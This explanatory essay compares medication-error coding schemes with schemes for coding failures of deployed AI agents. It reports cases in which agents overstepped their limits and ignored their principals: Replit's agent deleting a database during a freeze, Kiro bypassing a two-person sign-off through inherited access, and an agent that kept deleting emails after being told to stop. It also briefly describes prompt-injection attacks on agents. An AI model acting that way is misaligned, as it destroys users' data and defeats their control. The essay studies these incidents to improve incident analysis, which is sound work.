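# What the coding of AI agent failures can learn from medication error coding

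## Why compare agent failures with medication errors?

A deployed agent is an AI system in real use that acts on someone's behalf through tools or accounts. Such agents write and run code, tidy files, answer customers and spend money, and some of this goes wrong. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database during a code freeze, after he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, but the agent bought a dozen on his card for about $31. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes both in a set of 695 cases drawn from two public repositories. A failure is anything that goes wrong in an agent's work, whether or not it causes harm. An incident is a recorded event in which a failure caused or could have caused harm.

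Coding means assigning reports of agent failures or medication errors to categories that written rules define in advance. Medicine has coded medication errors this way since the 1990s. In the United States, fifteen organisations met in July 1995 as the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). According to NCC MERP's *25 Years of Building Medication Safety* (2020), the body that called the meeting had recognised that medication errors have many causes and that no organisation could deal with them alone. The council then wrote a shared definition, a taxonomy and a severity index. People who collect reports of agent failures are now at a similar point, using many schemes that do not match.

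### What coding is for

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) separates the analysis of a single incident, which reconstructs what happened and why, from analysis across incidents, which looks for recurring contributors and needs a common taxonomy to find them. Finding out why one database vanished, for example, requires the logs of that case but no categories.

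Most raw incident reports are free text, which is convenient for the person reporting. But as *Automatic Incident Triage in Radiation Oncology Incident Learning System* notes of radiotherapy, free text is hard to aggregate without qualified readers. *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports* adds that manual review can no longer keep up with the volume of reports, and gives the example of the UK's national system, which received 492,526 patient safety reports between April and June 2015.

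Coding many reports together can reveal things that no single report contains. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, coded 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents and similar AI systems, partly by how each one started. They classed 92 as safety failures that no attacker had triggered. They also found that an attacker triggers all 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a suite designed to test attacks on agents. A company that tested its agent only on InjecAgent would therefore learn nothing about failures like the one in which Replit's customer lost a database, and nobody could have seen that gap by reading the Replit report. Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents into twelve kinds of breakdown and found all twelve both where the user took part in each step and where the agent worked largely alone. This is some evidence that keeping a person involved does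 not eliminate whole categories of failure. It does not show how often each kind occurs, because the repositories include only publicized cases.

### Error, harm and near miss

Medicine keeps apart three terms that everyday speech runs together.

A medication error is a preventable event that may lead to inappropriate medication use or patient harm. Suppose a doctor orders the wrong dose of heparin, a blood thinner, and a pharmacist notices before dispensing it. PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient safety site, counts this as a medication error even though the patient never received the drug.

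An adverse drug event is harm caused by the use of a drug, with or without an error. For example, a patient with no history of allergy may have a severe allergic reaction to correctly prescribed penicillin, even though nobody made a mistake. PSNet reports a general estimate that about half of adverse drug events are preventable.

A near miss is a failure that someone caught or that, by luck, caused no harm. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) gives the example of a nurse who hands one patient's pills to the other patient in the room, who notices the mistake and alerts the nurse. A confused patient might have swallowed them. The heparin order is both a near miss and a medication error, while the penicillin reaction is neither.

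Collections of AI incidents differ on whether they include near misses. Sidhu and colleagues show that the definitions in the EU's AI Act and from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic body, require that harm has happened, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public repository, also includes events that nearly caused harm. A collection that follows the narrower rule would exclude an agent error that was caught in time, like the intercepted heparin order, and so lose the evidence about which checks work.

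Some agent reports don't fit any of the three terms neatly. In June 2025 researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data. Kumar and colleagues coded this as demonstrated rather than realised harm, because no customer harm was on record. It is hardly a near miss either, since nobody's real work had gone wrong. The closest hospital equivalent is probably a pharmacist noticing that two drugs have confusingly similar labels.

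### The case for the comparison

Agent failures tend to be recorded more like medication errors than like air accidents. Other industries also classify their mishaps, especially aviation, but a serious air accident gets its own investigation. A medication error often gets only a few lines from whoever was on shift, and an agent failure usually enters the record as a bug report, a complaint or a news story.

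In both fields, many people might write those lines. A clinician orders a drug, someone may transcribe the order, a pharmacist dispenses the drug, and a nurse, a relative or the patient administers it. An agent's action involves the developer of the model, the company that deployed it, the makers of its tools, the user, and sometimes a stranger who wrote the web page that the agent was reading. Each of them sees part of the event, and several may report it. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to legal records, and collected 602 candidate records, of which they merged 115 as duplicates.

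How bad an event turns out also depends heavily on luck. PSNet describes a near miss as indistinguishable from a preventable adverse event except for the outcome, and the same holds for agents. One user asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by Anthropic, to clean up a desktop, and a folder with roughly 15 years of family photographs disappeared. If the folder had held old installation files, the agent's conduct would have been the same, but probably no repository would have included the case. A study of only the harmful cases therefore uses a sample selected partly by chance.

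The strongest reason for the comparison, though, is that both kinds of error can have causes beyond the person or agent that made them. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000) argued that even an apparently single error usually comes from several converging factors, and that blaming an individual leaves those factors in place, so the same error is likely to recur. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, apply similar reasoning to agents. They place an agent's own errors of understanding or decision closest to the incident, and trace those errors back to how developers built the system and the circumstances in which it was working. For example, Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off that production changes required, and took a cloud service offline in mainland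 China for roughly thirteen hours. Coding this incident only as "agent error" would leave out the inherited access.

Blaming a nurse achieves little, partly because nobody can change a nurse the way a developer can retrain a model. "The agent did it" is therefore a more useful finding in software than "the nurse did it" is on a ward. It is still incomplete, because a retrained Kiro with the same inherited access could cause the same outage with a single bad decision.

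Three differences between the fields affect the whole comparison: copies of one agent tend to fail alike, agents change version often, and investigators can sometimes replay an agent's trace (the log of its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results).

### Four things a code may describe

A form for coding agent failures might offer the categories "data loss", "prompt injection" (an attack through instructions planted in text that the agent reads) and "avoidable". One event could fit all three, because they describe its result, its cause and whether it could have been prevented. Two coders could therefore tick different boxes and still agree about what happened.

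The Replit case shows how to separate the questions. The *failure type* is the observable form of the failure, here a deleted database. The *cause* is what brought it about, and a full account includes contributing factors, conditions that made the failure more likely without directly causing it. Here the agent could evidently still change the live database during the freeze. *Severity* is the amount of harm, and it needs two entries. Actual severity is the harm the failure did, and potential severity is the harm it could plausibly have done, for instance to a customer with no backup. *Preventability* is a judgment about whether a stated measure, available at the time, would have stopped the failure or its harm. A coder would have to state a measure such as restricting the agent to read-only access during the freeze.

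The type, cause and severity of a failure do not determine one another. Ezell and colleagues point out that when an agent sends private data to a third party, the explanation may include both a developer's failure to filter inputs and a web page with malicious text on it. Another agent could leak the same data with no attacker involved, which would be the same type of failure but require a quite different remedy. The nurse's mix-up with the pills has the same type and cause whether or not the second patient swallows them, and only the actual severity changes.

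### Measuring whether coders agree

Codes are worth counting only if two people who read the same report tend to choose the same code. When trained reviewers read the same medical record, their agreement on whether an adverse event occurred at all is "usually only moderate", according to PSNet.

The common measure of agreement between coders is kappa, which corrects for chance. If two coders judge whether each of 100 incidents involved serious harm, a kappa of 1 means they agreed on every incident, and a kappa of 0 means they agreed only as often as chance alone would produce.

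| | Coder B: no serious harm | Coder B: serious harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: no serious harm** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Coder A: serious harm** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 incidents, so observed agreement is 0.90. Now suppose that each coder had kept the same habits, choosing "no serious harm" nine times in ten, but without looking at the reports. They would both have chosen it for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the incidents, and both have chosen "serious harm" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

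kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

The drop from a raw agreement of 0.90 to a kappa of 0.44 is reasonable. At least one coder saw serious harm in 15 incidents, and they agreed on only 5 of those. Raw agreement is high because neither coder saw serious harm in the other 85. If coder B were replaced by someone who marked every report "no serious harm" without reading it, raw agreement with coder A would still be 0.90, but kappa would be 0. Bland makes the same point in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, using an imaginary observer who always answers "No".

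Kappa also depends on how common each category is. Bland gives a simple model in which each coder is right with a fixed probability. If that probability is 95% and half the incidents are truly serious, kappa is 0.81. If only 5% are truly serious, kappa for the same two coders falls to 0.45, nearly the figure in the worked example. So a kappa from one collection does not transfer to another with a different mix of cases.

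Some statisticians conclude that kappa is the wrong tool for lopsided data. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 0.84 and kappa was 0.04. They recommend a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gave 0.88, as it does for the table above. But one evaluator found four community trials, another found six and the third found none, so there was no trial that all three classed as a community trial. For anyone who wanted to count community trials, the kappa of 0.04 was therefore less misleading than the AC1 of 0.88.

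The same goes for serious incidents. In Bland's model, if 5 of 100 incidents are truly serious, coders who are right 95% of the time will each flag nine or ten as serious, about half of them wrongly. These coders are careful, but their count is nearly double the true number. A study that prints the whole table lets readers see both facts, which neither kappa nor AC1 can show alone. Sample size is also a problem, since by Bland's formula the 95% confidence interval around the 0.44 runs from about 0.12 to 0.77.

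Published studies often describe kappa values in words, usually with labels from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch introduced the labels to discuss one example, two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, and described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary". A kappa of 0.70 is "substantial" on their scale and "good" on the version Bland prefers, but only "moderate" on a stricter scale by McHugh that *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* presents in the context of clinical laboratories. Bland thinks that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment.

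## How is a medication error coded?

NCC MERP, the American council on medication errors, built its coding rules in three stages. It approved a definition of a medication error at its second meeting, adopted a severity index in 1996, and released a full taxonomy in March 1999. An invented case shows how the three are used together.

A 68-year-old woman with diabetes is in hospital with a chest infection. The ward's computerised ordering system is down, so a doctor writes her evening insulin on paper as "6U", meaning six units. The nurse, who is covering two wards, reads the U as a zero and injects 60 units. An hour later a second nurse finds the woman sweating and confused, with dangerously low blood sugar. A doctor gives her glucose through a drip, and she recovers. No one compares the chart with the dose and notices the tenfold overdose until she has recovered. She goes home on the day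 her doctors had planned.

### What counts as an error

A coder first has to decide whether the case is a medication error. NCC MERP's definition requires a preventable event that happens "while the medication is in the control of the healthcare professional, patient, or consumer", and lists where such events can arise, from prescribing and labelling to education and monitoring. The overdose clearly qualifies. The doctor's "6U" would arguably have qualified even if the nurse had read it correctly, because the definition covers events that may lead to harm, even if they do not.

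Anyone who records a medication error under this definition has judged it preventable, but does not have to say what would have prevented it. The World Health Organization's *Reporting and learning systems for medication errors* (2014) omits the word "preventable" and defines a medication error as a failure in the treatment process that harms or could harm the patient.

A shared definition also leaves open which events count as errors. The World Health Organization notes that some studies of drug administration count a dose given an hour early or late as an error, while others do not.

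### The eight categories

The taxonomy divides a report into eight categories. *Evaluating a Medical Error Taxonomy* (Brixey, Johnson and Zhang, 2002) describes what each category records. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the insulin case.

| Category | What it records | The insulin case |
|---|---|---|
| Patient information | Demographic details | Woman, 68 |
| Medication error event | Date, time, setting, and a description in free text | 14 March, 18:10, medical ward, with a short account |
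| Patient outcome | Severity, on the index from A to I | E |
| Product information | The product that the patient received or nearly received | Rapid-acting insulin, with brand and strength |
| Personnel involved | Who made the initial error, who perpetuated it, who discovered it | Doctor, first nurse, second nurse |
| Type of error | The form the error took | Improper dose: overdose |
| Causes | What brought the error about | Communication: misread abbreviation |
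| Contributing factors | Conditions in the surroundings or the organisation | Short staffing; ordering system down |

The personnel entry is the easiest to dispute. It attributes the initial error to the doctor because "U" is a risky abbreviation, and NCC MERP had listed misinterpreted abbreviations among the recurring problems with prescriptions as early as 1996. Another coder could argue that the doctor ordered the right dose and the nurse made the first mistake. The two coders would fill in the field differently even though they agreed on all the facts.

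Within a category, codes form a tree. "Improper dose" is a parent code, and overdose, underdose and extra dose are its children. Coders must pick the most specific code that the report supports. If the nurse had written only "wrong insulin dose given", the coder would have to use "improper dose".

Brixey and colleagues applied the taxonomy to 71 reports of user error with infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a vein at a set speed. The drug ran too fast in 54 reports and too slowly in six, while four recorded only that the rate was wrong. Under the rule, all 64 reports count towards "wrong rate" and only the 60 detailed ones count towards its children, so one total can still include both detailed and thin reports. If a coder instead put the four under "too fast" because most pump errors go that way, most of those codes would probably be right, but nobody using the database could tell the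 four guesses from observations.

### Type, cause and contributing factor

The taxonomy has 14 types of error, including dose omission, improper dose, wrong drug, wrong patient, wrong route and monitoring error. It has separate lists for causes and contributing factors. According to PowerPak, a site with courses for pharmacists, the main groups of causes are communication, confusion between drug names, labelling, human factors such as a miscalculated dose, and the packaging or design of the product.

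A tenfold insulin overdose can have several causes. A doctor might misplace a decimal point, a nurse might draw up the dose with the wrong syringe, or someone might misread the abbreviation "U" (for units) as a zero. These errors all have the same type, but banning "U" would prevent only the last one. Anesthesiology News' *ISMP* (2025) reports a count of errors by type from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which runs a national reporting programme in the United States. Of 1,016 errors that healthcare providers reported between July 2023 and June 2024, 300 involved an improper dose or quantity, more than any other type. The providers gave many different reasons for these 300 errors, and a hospital would need to know the causes to decide what to change.

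In one of the World Health Organization's examples, a pharmacist picked up propranolol, a heart drug, instead of prednisolone, a steroid, and labelled it with instructions to take eight tablets a day. The patient, who had a lung disease, took the first dose, soon had difficulty breathing, and later died. A coder could correctly record the type as wrong drug and add that the pharmacist took the wrong pack, but this would leave out why the packs were easy to confuse. The same manufacturer made both products and packed them almost identically, so another pharmacist could easily make the same mistake. The coder can record the packaging in the separate field for causes.

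The types of error overlap. Boxley, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023), in *A text mining approach to categorize patient safety event reports*, used 3,861 medication reports from ten American hospitals, which a pharmacist and patient safety analysts had coded by hand. Similar types, such as wrong strength and wrong concentration, were often indistinguishable in the free text, so the team merged the 14 types into eight. Even then, only 1,411 reports received exactly one type. The reports received 7,940 type codes in total, so adding up the types would give about twice as many errors as reports. One of the most common types, wrong time, also depends on a time window that each hospital sets.

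### Severity from A to I

The council's index gives each event one letter. NCC MERP's *Medication Error Index* cites Hartwig, Denger and Schneider's 1991 severity scheme for incident reports as its reference. The table paraphrases the current version of the index (NCC MERP, 2022) and varies the insulin case to fit each letter.

| Letter | Meaning | How the insulin case could have fitted |
|---|---|---|
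| **No error** | | |
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | The ward's paper charts leave room for "U" |
| **Error, no harm** | | |
| B | The error did not reach the patient | A pharmacist queries "6U" before anyone injects |
| C | It reached the patient but did no harm | The nurse gives 7 units, with no effect |
| D | It reached the patient, and staff had to monitor her to confirm that she was unharmed, or intervene to prevent harm | Staff check her blood sugar all night, and it stays normal |
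| **Error, harm** | | |
| E | Temporary harm that required intervention | She needs a glucose drip and recovers |
| F | Temporary harm that required a hospital stay or a longer one | She stays two extra days |
| G | Permanent harm | She has lasting brain damage |
| H | Intervention necessary to sustain life | She stops breathing and doctors intubate her |
| **Error, death** | | |
| I | Death | She dies |

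Harm means impairment of the body's structure or of physical, emotional or psychological function, or pain resulting from that impairment. An intervention may be as small as a change in therapy. A life-sustaining intervention supports the heart or breathing, as resuscitation does.

The 2022 revision changed the colours of the index's circular chart, which had shown death in green and "no error" in red (NCC MERP, 2022). The 2001 revision mattered more to coders because it expanded the definitions, added pain to the definition of harm, and widened the harmful categories to include errors that "may have contributed to" the harm.

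The last change lets coders classify some difficult cases. The World Health Organization describes a patient with two broken legs who died after symptoms of a large clot in the lung. On several days nobody had signed for the heparin injections that were meant to prevent clots. He might have died anyway, but a coder can still choose category I because the missed doses may have contributed to his death. Under a footnote to the index, an error of omission counts as reaching the patient, even when no drug was given.

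To help people choose a letter, NCC MERP (2001) arranged the index as a path of yes/no questions:

1. Did an actual error occur? If not, the letter is A.
2. Did it reach the patient? If not, B.
3. Did it contribute to or result in death? If so, I.
4. Did the patient come to harm? If not, the letter is D where the error made extra monitoring or preventive intervention necessary, and C where it did not.
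5. Did the error require an intervention necessary to sustain life? If so, H.
6. Was the harm permanent? If so, G.
7. Did the error require a hospital stay or prolong one? If so, F. If not, E.

For the woman in the invented case, the answers are yes, yes, no, yes, no, no and no, which gives category E. The coder never has to decide whether the case is "moderate" or "serious", and someone could check most of the answers in the patient's notes. That seems a clear improvement on a scale of adjectives, although *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) found that coders with the path agreed no better than coders with the index alone.

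The path also gives two odd results. A patient who feels sick for an hour after a wrong drug and needs no treatment ends up in E, although E's definition requires an intervention. If doctors had intubated the woman and she had also suffered permanent brain damage, the path would stop at H, and the letter would not show the permanent harm.

Most reports fall at the harmless end of the scale. Relias Media's *MedMARx report may aid in error prevention* describes 41,296 errors that 184 facilities reported for 2000 to MEDMARX, a national database that used the index. Of these, 97% did no harm, and 31% did not reach the patient. Nearly all the reports can therefore be distinguished only by the letters A to D, while the five letters for harm and death cover the remaining 3%.

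An error's category letter can also determine whether a hospital must report it. Duthie, Favreau and colleagues report in *Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of Medication Errors* that New York State required hospitals from June 2000 to report medication errors in categories G, H and I. The insulin overdose would have fallen below that threshold.

### How drug regulators code the same event

Drug regulators also collect reports of medication errors, mainly to learn about the risks of products. If nurses in many hospitals confuse two strengths of one insulin, a regulator may be able to have the label changed. The European Medicines Agency's *Good practice guide on recording, coding, reporting and assessment of medication errors* (2015), a draft for public consultation, leaves changes in clinical practice to patient safety organisations because such changes are outside the regulators' legal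 remit.

Regulators code their reports with MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. According to Australia's regulator, the TGA, it contains standardised terms for symptoms, diseases, device malfunctions and medication errors. MedDRA is a vocabulary, so a coder attaches as many terms as the report needs. For the insulin case, these would include "hypoglycaemia" (low blood sugar) for the reaction and "accidental overdose" for the error.

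LIMSWiki, a reference site on laboratory computing, explains that once the coder chooses a term, the broader groups above it follow automatically, up to the 27 classes at the top, and that one term can belong to several classes. This saves effort and prevents coders from inventing their own groupings. But the terms lack the labelled fields of the council's taxonomy. From the two terms alone, a reader cannot tell that the overdose came before the low blood sugar.

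The European Medicines Agency requires an individual report only when a medication error comes with a suspected adverse reaction, which excludes many errors that a hospital would want to record. When manufacturers learn of other errors, they summarise them in periodic safety reports. The woman's case would therefore need its own report. If a pharmacist had queried "6U" in time, no individual report would have been needed, although the hospital could still have coded the error as B. The guide does not cover deliberate overdose, misuse or off-label use.

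MedDRA changes far more often than NCC MERP's *Taxonomy of Medication Errors*. For version 29.0, released on 1 March 2026, MedDRA's maintainers processed 1,380 change requests and approved 1,042, according to the newsletter RegIntelHub. None of these added a group at the top two levels, so the new detail went in lower down. The taxonomy file on NCC MERP's website dates from July 2001.

### Forms for pooling and a framework for comparing

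Two other schemes cover patient safety as a whole, with medication as one part.

The Common Formats are standard sets of questions from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body. They are meant to let patient safety organisations pool reports from many hospitals, which requires the hospitals to answer the same questions. LOINC, a catalogue of codes for clinical questions and tests, reproduces the question about what best describes an incorrect dose. The possible answers are overdose, underdose, missed or omitted dose, extra dose, and unknown. The insulin case is an overdose. Much like a parent code, "unknown" lets a reporter stop without guessing.

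The Common Formats question counts missed doses as incorrect doses, whereas the council's taxonomy makes dose omission a separate type. Relias Media's *Medication errors* reports figures from an early national study in which omissions accounted for 1,689 errors and improper doses or quantities for 1,313. The Common Formats question would put both groups under "incorrect dose", raising that count from 1,313 to at least 3,002.

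The World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety is more general. It gives countries common concepts for incidents of every kind, including falls and surgical mistakes, so that they can compare and learn from systems that use different forms. Under this framework, the insulin overdose is a medication incident, one of many incident types. The framework also has separate classes for how someone detected an incident and what limited the damage. A coder could therefore record that the second nurse recognised the symptoms and that the glucose worked, whereas a coder using the council's taxonomy would mainly record who discovered the error.

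A broader scheme may be harder to apply consistently. *Comparing the usability and reliability of a generic and a domain-specific medical error taxonomy* (Taib, McIntosh and Caponecchia, 2012) found the council's taxonomy more reliable for medication errors than a generic one.

### What the design gets right and what it costs

The separate fields are probably the best feature of the council's design. They let a hospital count every overdose, look at the causes, and count how many of the patients were harmed, without recoding any reports. The decision path is also useful, even if it does not raise agreement, because two coders who choose different letters can find the question they answered differently.

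The council prefers that people reproduce the whole taxonomy unaltered, and it reviews requests to use only parts of it. But hospitals and governments have adapted it anyway, sometimes for good reasons. *Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists*, a study at a Chinese women and children's hospital, dropped types such as wrong rate and wrong patient because its setting was narrower. It also counted a dose as improper only if it was more than 20% off. A 15% overdose would therefore be missing from this hospital's records, though some other hospitals would record it as an error.

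Changing what the severity letters mean does more damage. The Egyptian Drug Authority's *Drug Therapy Problems and Medication Errors Reference Codes* (2025) credits the council for its severity codes and keeps the letters A to I, but it defines E as an error that "could have caused temporary harm" and I as one that "could have resulted in death". The insulin case is E in the American index because the woman recovered. An Egyptian coder would have to consider what 60 units could have done to her, and might well choose I. Because both databases would use the letters A to I, anyone who merged them would mix actual and potential severity.

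Completing eight categories with many fields each is also a lot of work for an error that did not delay the patient's discharge. Boxley and colleagues note that most safety reports go unanalysed while organisations concentrate on the few that involved serious harm. Some forms save time by including fewer questions. The Oregon Patient Safety Commission's *Type of medication or other substance event (Pharmacy)* assigns each event a single type by a fixed order of priority, which reduces the number of questions that follow. It therefore does not record overlaps between types, but its totals match the number of events.

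NCC MERP meant hospitals to use the taxonomy's codes for analysis, not as a reporting form. Hospitals could keep their own forms or design new ones from the taxonomy. A nurse can then write four lines and leave the coding to a pharmacist. This moves most of the work away from the ward, but the pharmacist can code only what the nurse wrote. In *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, a study of errors with electronic ordering systems, the researchers could assign a cause in only 403 instances (31%) because the reports varied so much in format and quality.

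The infusion pump reports had the same problem. Brixey and colleagues could code a human cause in only 36 of the 71 reports, and each time the only code that fitted was "performance deficit", which means little more than that someone performed badly. They blame the taxonomy for having too few codes for human factors. The reports are surely partly to blame too, because they came from a form for device problems that had no questions about human factors. The taxonomy did have a category for contributing factors, but only one of the 71 reports mentioned such a factor, a lack of training.

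## How are failures of deployed agents coded now?

The NCC MERP taxonomy has no equivalent for agent failures. More than a dozen schemes exist, and they differ mainly because their makers started from different evidence. Some people sorted news stories about AI failures. Security teams listed what an attacker could do to an agent, and legislators defined the events companies must report.

### General incident repositories

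The AI Incident Database covers all kinds of AI systems. Anyone can submit a news story or other public report. Editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event into one incident. Wang and colleagues counted 1,505 incidents in it on 17 June 2026.

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists the fields in the basic record as of September 2024: a number, a title, a description, a date, the alleged deployer and developer, and the parties allegedly harmed or nearly harmed. The record had no field for cause or severity. To find out why Claude Cowork removed the family photographs, a reader has to go through the description and the linked stories.

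Most of the coding happens in optional taxonomies, which annotators add on top of the basic record:

- The CSET taxonomy, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes harm. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has happened from harm that may yet happen.
- GMF stands for Goals, Methods and Failures. An annotator records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical cause made it fail, and marks each label as "known" or "potential".
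- MIT's causal taxonomy covers whether a human or an AI system brought the event about, whether this was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. A second MIT taxonomy sorts events by harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

The "known" and "potential" marks in GMF are useful because they let a coder record a suspected cause without later readers mistaking it for an observed one. There was a risk of that mistake with the four infusion pump reports that didn't say whether the wrong rate was too high or too low.

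Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database. A total from the CSET labels therefore counts only the incidents that somebody chose to annotate. If annotators had worked mainly on older incidents, for example, the total would include very few agent failures. The database deliberately hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. That is a fair reason to keep harm and cause separate, but it does not fix the gaps in coverage. MIT researchers also run a separate AI Incident Tracker, which re-annotates the database's incidents with the MIT taxonomies and adds the severity of the harm.

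The OECD's AI incident monitor uses software to group news stories into events and label them by harm, severity, people affected and place. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, but the monitor also lists hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. A near miss can therefore be listed as a hazard.

The OECD has also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, for people with first-hand knowledge of an event. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it has separate answers for a direct cause and a contributing factor, and more specific options such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. It also covers the system's autonomy and whether several systems interacted. Of the general schemes, it comes closest to the medication taxonomy's separate fields for causes and contributing factors.

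AIAAIC, the repository of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is larger, with 2,249 records in June 2026. It has fields for sector, technology, purpose, issue and kind of harm, though in 2024 only paying members could see the harm data. Agarwal and Nene found no field for cause or severity here either. They also object to some records, such as one about smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, because no AI system did anything wrong in that case. A count of AIAAIC records therefore includes public disputes about the AI industry.

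The two repositories overlap surprisingly little. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC incidents with 16 from the AI Incident Database that had "agent" in their titles, and found only six in both. Searching only the AI Incident Database would have missed 14 of the 30 distinct incidents, and searching only AIAAIC would have missed ten.

Researchers who combine the repositories usually have to recode the cases. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, did this for 499 incidents, using 14 failure modes and 41 harms. They left out the OECD monitor because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader. When a report did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, they assumed the worst case. In one incident a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as if the decision had been wrong and the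 user had suffered significantly. Their harm codes therefore mix actual and potential harm, much as a merger of the American and Egyptian medication codes would.

Agarwal and Nene propose a single set of 30 fields for all such databases. It would add both cause and severity, but not preventability.

### The Agent Incident Registry

General repositories rarely record what an agent could reach, what triggered it or who took the final step. Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to fill this gap. It contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record must have a source the team could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. They quarantined 52 leads without such support and excluded them from all the statistics.

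A record in the registry may describe a single event, a vulnerability or a whole attack campaign. If someone discloses a weakness and criminals later exploit it, the attack gets its own record only if it has a separate source and raises a separate question of harm. The totals are therefore counts of disclosures, and a campaign with thousands of victims counts as one record, as does the loss of a single folder.

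The registry's main strength is that it keeps apart several facts that a news story tends to merge:

- *Causal role* is who or what took the consequential step. The agent acted in 380 records, the AI system was the target in 69, and a person acted on its output in 36. In the other two, someone had only drawn a response out of the system.
- *Disclosure route* is how the event came to light. There are 110 attacks or attempts seen in real use, 92 safety failures without an attacker, 199 weaknesses that researchers or vendors disclosed responsibly, and 86 research demonstrations.
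- *Mechanism* covers the kind of system, the trigger, the guardrails and the agent's autonomy in the event. For instance, Replit's agent counts as semi-autonomous, because it issued several commands without approval for each one but was working on a task that its user had delegated.
- *Outcome* is whether a real party suffered a consequence.

Disclosed weaknesses and demonstrations make up 285 of the 487 records, or 59%. In a hospital, most of these would probably fall into category A of the medication index, which covers circumstances that could cause an error. Counting all 487 as failures in real use would be badly misleading, and the disclosure field makes this easy to avoid. A demonstration can still cause harm, however. In one research demonstration, code under an attacker's control ran on the computers of 16 people who had not consented, so the registry records it as realised harm.

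Outcome has only two values, so buying a dozen unwanted eggs and losing a company's database would both count as realised harm. The team tried to record bands of financial loss and whether the agent's action was reversible, but too few sources gave this information.

What happened to the controls is unknown in 390 of the 487 records, and the agent's level of tool access is unknown in all of them. When a source does not mention a guardrail, the coder enters "unknown" rather than assuming there was none. This is the right rule, but it leaves most records with very little information about whether anything could have stopped the failure.

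Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they declare this as a conflict of interest that bears on both collection and coding. A security company has a reason to find many attacks and describe them as serious. The strict rule for realised harm and the team's attention to failures without an attacker both work against this. But one curator made or settled the first labels, and the second reviewer could see those labels while checking. A planned correction process independent of the employer was not yet running when the team froze the data.

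### Twelve ways for people and agents to fail each other

Wang and colleagues coded what broke down between an agent and the people who used or encountered it. They searched AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database by product name, by the tag "agentic" and by words in titles, and found 950 unique candidates. They excluded 255 of these, including 52 because the agent had not caused an actual failure or harm. The remaining 695 incidents therefore include few near misses.

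They screened 280 of the 2,775 records the search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the collection is missing about 230 eligible incidents, or a quarter of the total. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of categories seems fairly complete.

Two of the researchers derived the categories from 200 randomly chosen incidents. They described the breakdown in each incident, grouped similar descriptions and revised the definitions over more than sixteen rounds. They also coded autonomy as low when the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and as high when the agent led the work while the user delegated, approved or watched. For each failure mode, the table gives the number of incidents at each level of autonomy and an example at high autonomy.

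| Stage | Failure mode | Low | High | Example at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | A support agent called "Sam" invented a company policy, and customers believed it |
| | Unclear provenance | 184 | 40 | Amazon created listings from retailers' websites, and shoppers took them for the retailers' own |
| | Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | Claude Cowork removed family photographs while tidying a desktop |
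| | Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze |
| | Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | A coding agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | Lovable's agent reversed a login check, and more than 170 apps went live with the flaw |
| | No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | A Cursor agent deleted a firm's database and backups in about nine seconds |
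| | Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 | An OpenClaw agent went on deleting emails after its user told it to stop |
| | No effective repair | 22 | 20 | Google's Antigravity deleted a drive partition and bypassed the recycle bin |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 | 13 | Customers talked a vending agent into zero prices until the venture went broke |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 | Amazon's Kiro used an engineer's inherited access |
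| | Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 | A Tesla driver held the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes before a fatal crash |

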